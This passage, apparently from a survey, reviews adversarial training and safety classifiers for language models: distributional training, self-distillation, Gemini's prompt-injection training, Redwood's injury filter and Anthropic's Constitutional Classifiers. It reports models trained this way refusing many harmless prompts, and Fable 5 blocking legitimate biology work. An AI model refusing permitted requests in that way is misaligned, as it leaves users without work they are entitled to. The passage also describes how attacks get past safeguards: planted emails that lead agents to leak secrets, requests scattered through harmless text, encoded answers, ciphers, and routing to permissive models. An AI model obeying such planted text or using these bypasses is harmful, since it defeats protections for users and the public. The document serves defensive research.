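Their remedy, Distributional Adversarial Training, gets new starting points from their backwards search with a diffusion model. For each of 100 harmful requests they took a harmful answer $y$, sampled 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best on the model they were about to train. That gave 1,600 prompts, and they ran continuous training around each. The whole objective is

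$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\mathrm{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_\delta\big(\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(\bar y\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big] + \lambda L_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $L_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the penalty on drift.

The paper also proves a bound. Let $R_{\mathrm{pop}}$ be the average worst-case loss over the prompts that really precede harmful answers in natural language, and let $R_{\mathrm{diff}}$ be the same average over the diffusion model's prompts. Suppose the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the sampler's error, measured as the total variation distance between the two distributions of prompts and averaged over harmful answers. (Total variation is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any set of outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 1.) Then

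$$|R_{\mathrm{pop}} - R_{\mathrm{diff}}| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

For each harmful answer, the two risks are averages of the same loss over two distributions of prompts. The loss lies between $-M$ and $M$, so these averages differ by at most $2M$ times the total variation distance between the distributions. Averaging over the harmful answers proves the result.

This bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is well below 1, because two averages of numbers between $-M$ and $M$ can never differ by more than $2M$. Hu and colleagues assume a value of $\varepsilon$ instead of measuring one. The theorem also concerns the sampler's full distribution, but the training used only the 16 most effective prompts out of every 1,000. I would be surprised if anyone could show $\varepsilon$ to be small for open-ended text, but the experiments don't depend on the bound.

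The experiments tested each model on 100 other harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded at least once. "Repeated asking" means sending the plain request 1,000 times. The last column gives the percentage of harmless prompts that each model answered. These prompts come from the XSTest test set and superficially resemble harmful ones.

| Model and training | Gradient search | Attacker model | Scrambling | Repeated asking | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | Harmless prompts answered |
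|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, none | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Continuous | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Continuous and discrete mixed | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion prompts, no perturbation | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| Distributional | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, none | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
| Continuous | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
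| Continuous and discrete mixed | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
| Distributional | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

The method needs both varied prompts and perturbation. The model was still vulnerable to scrambling when trained without perturbation, and to the diffusion model when trained without varied prompts. Latent adversarial training, which perturbs hidden activations instead of embeddings, did no better here than continuous training, and attacks succeeded on 94% of requests.

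The effectiveness of the sampled prompts mattered more than their number. Hu and colleagues trained models on either the 16 most effective or the 16 least effective prompts per request. Adjusted for how many harmless prompts each model answered, resistance to diffusion prompts was 78% with the most effective prompts and 39% with the least effective. Training on a single effective prompt per request gave 46%.

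Most of the improvement in the "any attack" column comes from diffusion prompts, and the test prompts came from the same kind of sampler as the training prompts. The test prompts made different requests, so the model did not just memorize the training requests. But the five attacks did not include translating requests or putting them in the past tense, the failures that motivated the work.

The figures also depend on how well the testers run the attacks. Akhondzadeh and colleagues retested the released Qwen model and found that at least one attack succeeded on 44% of requests, compared with 18% in Hu and colleagues' tests. Nearly all of the difference came from their version of the attacker-model attack, which succeeded on 35% of requests, compared with 0% for Hu and colleagues' version. Their version was also about twice as effective as Hu and colleagues' against the untrained model. On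 the other attacks, the two sets of results for the released model were within three points of each other.

### Refusing at the start and recovering later

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on what it has already written. Refusing an adversarial prompt from the start is therefore a different skill from refusing after a few words of compliance. Akhondzadeh and colleagues show that the usual training losses can reward a model for refusing from the start without requiring it to stop once it has begun to comply.

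Let $w$ be a compliant opening, such as "Sure, here is". Let $\rho$ be the probability that the model produces it when attacked, and let $r(w)$ be the probability that the model still ends up refusing after writing it. The overall chance of a refusal is

$$r(\varnothing) = \Pr(\text{refuse without passing through } w) + \rho\, r(w)$$

Suppose that $\rho$ is one in 1,000 and that two models behave identically except after the opening "Sure, here is", where one always recovers and the other never does. Their overall refusal rates differ by 0.1 percentage points. Their training loss is the same, because the loss adds up probabilities along a reference refusal, which doesn't begin with that opening. Training therefore doesn't favor the model that recovers.

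Distributional training has an extra term that makes a sample harmful answer less likely. This term does not close the gap, because at each point it penalises only the answer's next token. A model can reduce that token's probability to zero and move the probability either to a word that starts a refusal or to a synonym that carries on complying, and the penalty is the same in both cases.

The proof assumes that training could set the model's behaviour after each opening separately. In a real network the same parameters produce all of this behaviour, so learning to refuse in one place may well carry over to others. The proof shows that the loss doesn't require recovery, but experiments are needed to find out whether trained models recover.

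To find out, the researchers took 59 harmful answers that the untrained Qwen model had written, supplied the first few tokens of each as if the trained model had written them, and let it continue. With no tokens supplied, the distributionally trained model nearly always refused. With eight, it no longer refused directly, but it seldom gave the harmful answer either. Mostly it stopped abruptly or repeated the same tokens. This is better than compliance, but it suggests that the model had learned very little about what to do once a harmful answer has begun.

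Its refusals were also oddly uniform. Of 100,000 responses to plain harmful requests, 99.66% were identical. The training had raised the probability of the model's stock phrase, "Sorry, I can't do that", and made refusals with different wording far less likely than they were before any adversarial training.

### Training on the model's own answers

An earlier remedy, from Qi and colleagues in 2025, was to train on examples that begin with harmful text and then turn into a refusal. Those examples are fixed in advance, so they may not match the openings the current model produces. Adversarial Self-Distillation uses the model's own answers instead.

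Two copies of the model take part. The student receives the attacked prompt $\tilde x$ and writes an answer $y$. The teacher is a frozen copy from the start of the round, and it receives the original request $x$, which it normally refuses. At every position in the student's answer, the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token, as though it had written the same words so far. The student then moves towards the teacher's probabilities. With $p_t$ for the student's distribution at position $t$ and $q_t$ for the teacher's, the loss at that position is

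$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,q_t) = \sum_v p_t(v)\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over possible next tokens. Suppose that after "Sure, here is" the student gives 90% to a word that continues the harmful answer and 10% to one that turns back, and the teacher has these the other way round. The loss is then $0.9\ln 9 - 0.1\ln 9$, or about 1.76. It would be zero if the two agreed. Because the sum weights each token by the student's own probability, the largest penalties fall on words that the student likes and the teacher doesn't.

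Only answers that the judge scores as harmful count towards this loss. To save memory, the researchers store the teacher's 100 most likely tokens and group the rest. The penalty on drift works the same way, with both copies answering the same harmless prompt. For Llama, they also tell the teacher that the request is harmful and that it must refuse.

They prove that the student's chance of recovering from any opening $w$ is close to the teacher's if their continuations are similar enough:

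$$|r_{\text{student}}(w) - r_{\text{teacher}}(w)| \le \sqrt{K(w)/2}$$

Here $K(w)$ is the expected sum of the token losses over the rest of the answer. It equals the divergence between the two distributions of complete continuations, so by Pinsker's inequality it limits how much the probability of any event, including an eventual refusal, can differ between them.

In practice, the bound is useful only when the loss is very small. To guarantee that the two stay within 10 percentage points, $K(w)$ can be at most 0.02, which over 200 tokens allows an average loss of 0.0001 per token. At 0.01 per token, the bound reaches 100 points and rules nothing out. The bound also doesn't help if the teacher fails to recover. The trained student recovered more often than its first teacher, so something the proof doesn't cover must have contributed.

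The results below come from the researchers' own tests of all the models, again as percentages of 100 requests.

| Model and training | Gradient search | Attacker model | Scrambling | Repeated asking | Diffusion prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, none | 91 | 92 | 99 | 29 | 98 | 100 |
| Distributional | 6 | 35 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 44 |
| Self-distillation, 5 rounds | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 14 |
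| Distributional, then self-distillation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B, none | 59 | 70 | 100 | 37 | 99 | 100 |
| Distributional | 2 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 47 |
| Self-distillation, 7 rounds | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 |

Self-distillation clearly beat distributional training on the combined measure. The Llama figure is somewhat too favorable, because the researchers trained for ten rounds and reported the round that did best on these test requests. Attacks succeeded on 14% of the requests after round nine and 16% after round ten. Each result also comes from a single training run.

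The evidence on recovery is less consistent. On Qwen, the self-distilled model refused more often than the distributionally trained one after compliant openings of every length tested. On Llama, it had no such advantage. When given the first eight tokens of a compliant response, both models complied 9% of the time, and the distributionally trained model explicitly refused 16% of the time, compared with 6% for the self-distilled one. Llama's lower attack rate therefore can't be attributed to better recovery, at least as this test measures it.

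### The cost in harmless requests

All this training barely lowered the models' scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but the trained models answered far fewer of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest. The table shows, in percent, accuracy on two multiple-choice tests (MMLU and the harder half of ARC) and the share of harmless prompts answered.

| Model and training | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | Harmless prompts answered |
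|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, none | 78.9 | 60.4 | 84.0 |
| Distributional | 77.3 | 58.4 | 50.0 |
| Self-distillation | 78.2 | 59.2 | 31.2 |
| Distributional, then self-distillation | 75.5 | 58.3 | 35.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, none | 63.8 | 52.8 | 80.0 |
| Distributional | 63.1 | 51.7 | 42.4 |
| Self-distillation | 63.3 | 52.2 | 44.0 |

The self-distilled Qwen model lost less than one point on MMLU, but the share of harmless XSTest prompts it answered fell from 84% to 31%. XSTest uses prompts chosen as likely to set off a false alarm, so the refusal rate in ordinary use would be much lower. Refusals rose from 8% to 68% on prompts with a harmless double meaning and from 4% to 64% on figurative language. The model seems to have become sensitive to words like "kill". When asked how to terminate a Python process, it called the request inappropriate and then gave the commands.

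Without the penalty on drift, the model answers almost no harmless prompts after training. In a one-round comparison on Llama, the model trained by self-distillation answered 75.6% of the harmless prompts with the penalty and none without it. The model trained on written-out refusals answered 40.4% of them with a penalty and 1.2% without one.

The researchers continued that last kind of training, with its penalty, for three rounds. By then, none of 227,944 attacks on the training requests succeeded, and attacks succeeded on only 2% of the test requests. But the model answered only 3.6% of the harmless prompts. It would rank above every single-method model in the previous table if judged by attack success alone.

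This makes defences hard to compare. On Qwen, self-distillation let fewer attacks succeed than distributional training but refused many more harmless prompts, and some of its lead may come from refusing more. On Llama the two refused about equally often, which makes that comparison fairer. To address the problem, Hu and colleagues trained many versions of their model with different penalties and attack strengths and plotted robustness against helpfulness. Versions that answered harmless prompts nearly as often as the original model were about as resistant to diffusion prompts as earlier methods were at their more cautious settings.

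### Instructions hidden in emails and web pages

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that an assistant may read, telling it to do something its user never asked for. The assistant should ignore these instructions and finish the user's task instead of refusing. A model trained only to refuse harmful requests may follow a planted instruction, because the instruction may be quite ordinary, such as to forward a message.

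Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google DeepMind trained Gemini to do this. In their main test, an attacker tries to make the model send out private information, such as a passport number, that appears earlier in the conversation. The attacker doesn't know the information or the conversation, so the planted text $a$ has to work across many of them:

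$$\max_a\;\mathbb{E}_{u,s}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{the model sends } s \text{ to the attacker}\}\big]$$

Here $u$ is the user's side of the conversation, $s$ is the secret, and the bracket is 1 if the attack works and 0 otherwise. A simple program can check whether the model called the right function with the secret in it, so there is no need for the unreliable judges used in tests for harmful text. Finding an effective attack against Gemini 2.0 without defences cost less than $10.

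To build their training data, the researchers wrote a wide range of conversations involving different tools and kinds of private data. They ran automated attacks on these and used the successful attacks as examples from which a model wrote thousands more. To get a good response to each, they added a warning to the prompt, let the model answer again, and kept the answers that ignored the planted text and did what the user wanted. Gemini 2.5 learned to give such answers without the warning through supervised training on these examples and additional adversarial training by reinforcement learning.

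Self-distillation is similar. In both methods, the model itself produces the safe answer under easier conditions. This keeps the training target close to how the model already writes, which limits the damage to its other abilities.

The table shows how often the best attack of each kind succeeded, in percent, when the researchers ran new searches against each model. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar.

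| Tool and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, branching search by an attacker model | 99.8 | 53.6 |
| Email, attacker model with a critic | 66.2 | 40.8 |
| Email, random tokens | 74.8 | 4.2 |
| Calendar, branching search by an attacker model | 100 | 94.6 |
| Calendar, attacker model with a critic | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Calendar, random tokens | 98.6 | 0 |

The average fall is 47 percentage points. Strings of random tokens almost stopped working, even with the unfamiliar tool, but plain-language attacks remained effective. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 was also more capable. Shi and colleagues think its greater capability may have made it more vulnerable, since a model that is better at following instructions can also be better at following an attacker's.

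The researchers also tried the old attacks on the new model. A set of 1,799 prompts built against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness without the new searches.

Adding the warning back at run time cut the worst result from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning alone had held the same attack to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0. But the warning is an instruction not to reveal private information, which users sometimes want an assistant to pass on. Shi and colleagues see adversarial training as one layer of defense among several, and the public versions of Gemini have further safeguards around the model.

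They report no noticeable loss of ability, citing a public leaderboard score that matched those of other top models. That is encouraging compared with the over-refusal in the smaller models, but a general leaderboard is a coarse check and would probably not reveal that a model had begun to reject legitimate instructions in a document.

OpenAI runs a similar loop for the agent in its Atlas browser, which can click and type on web pages for its user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) announced an automated red team trained by reinforcement learning. According to DCOD's *ChatGPT Atlas* (2026), the red team tests a planted text in a simulator, gets back a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and then revises the text. Outside attackers can't see that reasoning in the same detail, so OpenAI should be able to find some weaknesses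 before they do.

The attacks can take tens or even hundreds of steps. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes a demonstration in which the user wanted only an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. TechInformed reported that after the red team found a new class of attacks, OpenAI released a version of the agent trained against them. In a passage quoted by ITPro, OpenAI said that it continuously trains new versions against its best attacker, "prioritizing the attacks where the target agents currently fail".

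Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection, much like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In August 2026 the security firm Zenity showed that planted instructions could still take over several companies' browser agents, including OpenAI's Atlas, which it rated the best protected of those it tested. Zenity had told OpenAI of its findings in January, and OpenAI said it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in the year, according to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*.

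## Safety filters trained against red teams, in research and in deployment

A developer can also train a second model, called a classifier, to check the output of the model that writes the text, which stays unchanged. The classifier scores how likely each text is to be harmful, and the system blocks any text that scores above a threshold. People then try to get harmful text past the classifier, and the developer trains it on the texts that get through. Redwood Research built a filter like this for its injury project, published in 2022. Anthropic has used the same basic design since May 2025 to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

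### Redwood's injury filter

In Redwood's experiment, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters generated the next sentence of a story from the previous three. The filter, a classifier with 304 million parameters, had to reject any sentence that introduced an injury, and the language model then generated another. Ziegler and colleagues defined a catastrophic failure as an injury that the filter let through.

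Before three rounds of attack, the filter was trained on 166,210 snippets, each made up of three sentences and a proposed fourth. Contractors labelled about a tenth of them as containing an injury. Snippets marked "unsure" counted as injuries in training, which made the filter more cautious.

In the first round, contractors wrote snippets by hand on a web page that showed the filter's score, from 0 for safe to 1 for injurious. They submitted 1,492 snippets that they thought were injurious but that scored below 0.05. Next, GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, paraphrased these snippets, and the researchers kept the 12,514 paraphrases that the filter still accepted. In the last round, contractors produced another 4,904 examples with a rewriting tool. Labellers then found injuries in 46% of the handwritten examples, 21% of the paraphrases and 62% of the tool-assisted rewrites, so only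 about 6,000 of the nearly 19,000 training examples were real failures.

The rewriting tool highlighted the words that most affected the filter's score, using the gradient of the score with respect to each word's embedding. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed replacements that a language model rated as plausible in that position, sorted by how much each would lower the score. Attackers use a similar gradient search to write jailbreaks, but here a person chose each change and checked that the text still described someone getting hurt. Redwood needed people because no program could reliably make that check. It had also tried to train a language model as the adversary, without success.

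The researchers timed contractors attacking the filter before and after adversarial training to measure its effect. The table gives the average number of minutes per successful attack.

| Filter | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 | 13 |
| After all three rounds | 44 | 26 |

The 44-minute figure is the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 31 to 67. Every version of the filter trained on the same number of snippets, with adversarial examples replacing random ones, so the improvement came from the kind of example, not from extra data. The final filter stopped most attacks written against earlier versions. Attacks written against the final filter worked nearly as well on earlier versions, which suggests that most of the remaining weaknesses were there from the start and were not created by the training.

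Still, the training only doubled the work attackers had to do. That would matter to a company whose attackers give up after 15 minutes, but it is very far from the ultra-high reliability Redwood wanted.

### What a strict threshold can do

The filter did well on ordinary stories mostly because of its threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers asked contractors to compare sentences from the filtered and unfiltered systems, then chose the strictest value at which the filtered sentences were still almost as good. That value was about 0.002, far below the 0.05 that contractors had to score under when writing training examples.

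At that threshold the filter rejected about 25% of harmless snippets. In use it rejected 50–60% of the generator's proposals, so the system needed two or more attempts for each sentence it produced. Contractors still preferred the filtered sentence about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. Redwood could tolerate so many false alarms because the generator could always write another sentence.

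Redwood first estimated, from very few failures, that the filter failed on 0.003% of ordinary inputs before adversarial training and 0.002% after it. In the published results, the original and final filters each missed two of the 2,447 snippets containing injuries in a random sample of 100,033. With only two failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about an eighth of the estimate to three and a half times as high. The data therefore give no good evidence that adversarial training helped on ordinary inputs, but they show that it did no obvious harm.

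At a failure rate of 0.003%, finding one failure by random sampling would require labelling about 30,000 snippets, at a cost of around $10,000. A contractor with the rewriting tool could find one in 13 minutes, for about $8. Most of the saving comes from searching deliberately, since even without the tool a contractor at the same wage would have cost about $12.

The two methods also find different failures. Contractors could write the fourth sentence themselves, so they could use sentences that the generator would almost never propose. An $8 success shows that some text gets past the filter, but the complete system might run for a very long time without producing that text.

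### Redwood's reassessment

A few months later, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* called the tone of the original announcement too positive. After the paper came out, a researcher using the rewriting tool took about 40 minutes to come up with a sentence that began "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly" and continued with irrelevant phrases about patrol boats and spying. The filter gave it a 0.10% probability of being injurious, which was below the threshold.

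The example undermined one encouraging result in the paper. A researcher had rated ten successful attacks on each version of the filter, without knowing which version they targeted, and the attacks on later versions seemed less violent. But Redwood had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping some injury in the text, so they wrote borderline cases. In a typical one, a character's remark hints that somebody else had slit a throat the day before. The attacks may therefore have become milder as much because of these instructions as because the filter improved. Since the training data contained few plainly violent failures, it isn't surprising that such failures remained.

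The filter also learned little from the attacks it was trained on. Redwood found that, at an ordinary cutoff of 0.5, it classified more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although most contained injuries. It stopped many such attacks at the strict threshold, so the training had apparently raised their scores slightly without teaching the filter to recognise the injuries. Redwood thought the model was too small to learn much from about 6,000 examples.

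Redwood's researchers updated the filter only once while contractors were using the final tool, and many contractors found a simple trick and kept repeating it. The researchers suspected that the filter had partly learned to detect telltale signs of attack text, which would improve its measured robustness without making it safer on other text. They concluded that they should have updated the filter much more often, as Akhondzadeh and colleagues later did with their models.

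Finally, Redwood criticized the task for testing ability rather than intent, so a larger model would have done better, but the researchers wouldn't have learned much about alignment. Redwood proposed counting only injuries that the new sentence describes vividly, and training the generator instead of a filter. A very weak model would then almost never fail, because describing an injury vividly takes some skill, and a model with that skill should also be able to learn to avoid such descriptions.

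### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed instead to stop universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. They reasoned that a non-expert trying to make a weapon needs help with many steps and can't tell a good answer from a bad one, so an occasional success would be of limited use.

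A simplified model shows why this might work. If an attacker gets a fully detailed answer at each step with probability 0.6, the chance of getting one at all $N$ steps is

$$0.6^N$$

or about 0.6% for ten steps and 0.004% for twenty. The 60% comes from the most successful participant in their red-teaming exercise. The calculation treats the steps as independent and equally hard, however, and an attacker could do better by filling the gaps from other sources. Sharma and colleagues present their own version, which also allows for partial answers, as an illustration and not an estimate.

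The system has two classifiers, one that checks the user's prompt and one that checks the answer as the model writes it. Both learn from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for every category. Other programs translate and paraphrase them and put them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model then generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The researchers add a large set of harmless conversations to the training data to reduce false alarms.

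This differs from Redwood's method mainly in that language models wrote most of the training data, because they had become good enough to do so. Anthropic could therefore change the rules and generate a new training set without hiring people to label thousands of examples.

The output classifier has to decide when to stop an answer before seeing all of it. At each token $k$ it produces a score $s_k$, an estimate of the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Once the system has stopped an answer, a lower score later on can't restart it, so the highest score so far is what counts. Training on that maximum alone is unstable, because at each step only the highest-scoring token gets corrected. The researchers therefore used a mixture:

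$$p_k = (1-\omega)\,s_k + \omega \max_{j\le k} s_j$$

The weight $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. The classifier therefore gets feedback on every token early on and is later trained on the decision it will make in use.

### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype. It invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part over two months. Participants had ten forbidden questions and knew how the system worked. A language model scored each answer against a list of key points from an unguarded model's answers, and an answer counted if it got at least half the unguarded score.

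The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants had spent at least 3,000 hours on the task, and more likely about 4,700. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, but no report answered more than five in as much detail as the unguarded model.

In many of the best-scoring reports, participants exploited the grading. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others produced very long answers that earned points through their length. One report seemed to succeed completely, but only because a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

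Willison (2025), a software developer, criticised the choice to look only for universal jailbreaks in a blog post, arguing that a jailbreak for some of the questions would already show worrying gaps. By that standard the prototype had gaps, since four reports contained a jailbreak for even the hardest question and more than 30 contained one for the easiest. Whether these gaps matter depends on whether an attacker needs nearly every answer, as Anthropic assumed. That assumption is reasonable for a beginner with many problems to solve, but much less so for an expert who is stuck on one.

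The prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a usable product. Anthropic then built a cheaper version with better training data and rules limited to chemical weapons. In a test of 5,681 automatically generated jailbreak attempts of kinds absent from its training data, the success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to under 5% with them. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

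Anthropic opened this practical version to the public for a week in February 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. Successful methods included ciphers, role play and code words for dangerous substances.

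The public test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants learned immediately whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker might have to test it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them. But the prototype had withstood a similar number of hours of attack, and its participants also got some feedback. The prototype was probably harder to break partly because it refused nearly half of all queries.

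### What broke, and the system that replaced it

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) red-teamed the original design further and found two general weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through a longer, harmless text and have the model put it back together. They could also get the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had read the prompt. The output classifier did not receive the prompt, so it could not decode such an answer.

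These tricks are less useful to an attacker because the model does worse work while following them. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 49% under one such attack and 32% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers, since somebody might find a third that reduces performance even less.

Their first remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It increased the safeguard's compute by 50%. To reduce this, they built a cascade in which a small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. A false alarm at the first stage only leads to a second check, so the small classifier can be set to flag exchanges more readily.

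The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of activations that the guarded model already produces as it writes. In the researchers' worked example, a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

Training a probe like this raises a difficulty, because each label applies to a whole exchange and most of a harmful exchange may be harmless. If a polite opening leads to a dangerous answer, ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving the opening a low score. The researchers averaged the probe's raw score over 16 tokens at a time, to give $\bar z_t$, and weighted the loss at each position by

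$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

With $\tau=1$, a position that scores +2 gets about 400 times the weight of one that scores −4. In a harmful exchange, the training therefore concentrates on the part that looks dangerous and gives little weight to the opening. In a harmless exchange, it concentrates on the worst false alarm. The averaging stops a single odd token from triggering a refusal, which matters because the system can make a mistake at every token. If each token in a 500-token answer independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a false alarm, the system would wrongly stop about one answer in 200.

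The probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, so the final system combines their scores, weighted 55% and 45%. It does this for the roughly 5.5% of traffic that the probe forwards. The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

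| Design | Computing cost (original = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Red-team queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The large fall in compute is well supported, but the evidence for greater robustness is much weaker because the red teams found so few jailbreaks. If the exchange classifier were no harder to break than the original pair, and the queries were independent, a difference at least this favourable would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. For the final system, the probability is about one in seven. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments between testing the exchange classifier and testing the cascade, so the later rows are not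 strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Nobody had found one in the cascade's bounty programme either, but expert red teamers outside the programme later broke the cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The bounty result therefore poorly predicted what stronger attackers could do.

Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system, using the figure of 0.38 percentage points published in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues later rebuilt and tuned the original design, and their version refused 0.073% of requests. Compared with that version, the drop is about a third. One refusal in 2,000 requests is low enough for a product, and Anthropic says the new system adds roughly 1% to computation.

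### The filters in products in 2026

An average refusal rate can hide serious problems for one group of users. Anthropic's Fable 5, released in 2026, is more capable in biology than earlier models, and Anthropic said at launch that it had deliberately made the safeguards stricter than ideal. The system at first blocked almost all biology questions, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Blocked questions went to Opus 5, an older and weaker model, in what Anthropic calls a fallback.

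A fallback makes a false alarm less harmful, much as letting the generator try again did in Redwood's experiment. The user still gets an answer, though possibly a worse one. Even so, users complained that harmless requests set off the filter and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. The filter still blocked work that could serve either medicine or weapons, including some virology and toxicology.

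Anthropic has since made access depend partly on who is asking. Its *System Card* (2026) describes two forms of the model it released that September: Fable 5.1, for general use, and Mythos 5.1, the same model with a different level of safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a biology access programme, now in place, that was developed with the US government. This partly solves a problem that no classifier can solve from text alone, since a vaccine researcher and a weapon maker may ask the same question.

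In the most serious failure so far, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers from May 2025 to April 2026. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes the risk report, published in August, in which Anthropic disclosed this. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so people reviewing flagged conversations would not have seen these exchanges.

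Outside vendors had vetted most of these people, often not well enough to keep out someone seeking a weapon. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red teaming. This is fairly reassuring about what happened, although the model screened 133 million exchanges and may have missed some. It is not evidence that the safeguard was good. Red teamers had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguard, but only where it was running.

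Some evidence suggests that the classifiers hindered real projects where they did run. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (2026) summarises five cases from a misuse report that Anthropic published in September. In one, from May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military institute.

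In another case, a researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers kept the researcher away from Anthropic's more capable models, and Anthropic judged that the weaker ones gave only limited help. Anthropic was assessing its own safeguard, and the report can't include cases that Anthropic never detected.

The chikungunya case also shows how an attacker can get around a filter without breaking it. The request came through an intermediary platform that automatically sent prompts Claude refused to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator came back with new identities.

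### How much carried over from research to product

Jared Kaplan, Samuel Bowman, Jan Leike and Ethan Perez commented on drafts of Redwood's paper and also co-wrote Anthropic's first paper on its classifiers. This overlap makes some transfer of know-how plausible, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's design came from Redwood's, and filtering a model's output is a fairly obvious idea. OpenAI also screens for dangerous biology in two stages, starting with a fast classifier that only identifies the topic.

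Anthropic's results support parts of Redwood's explanation for its failure. Redwood had blamed a small classifier and attacks that were too few and too similar. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers became more robust with larger models, more training data and more varied transformations of that data. Redwood had also wanted more frequent updates. With each new design, Anthropic addressed weaknesses that attackers had found in the previous one, though over months rather than within a single round of data collection.

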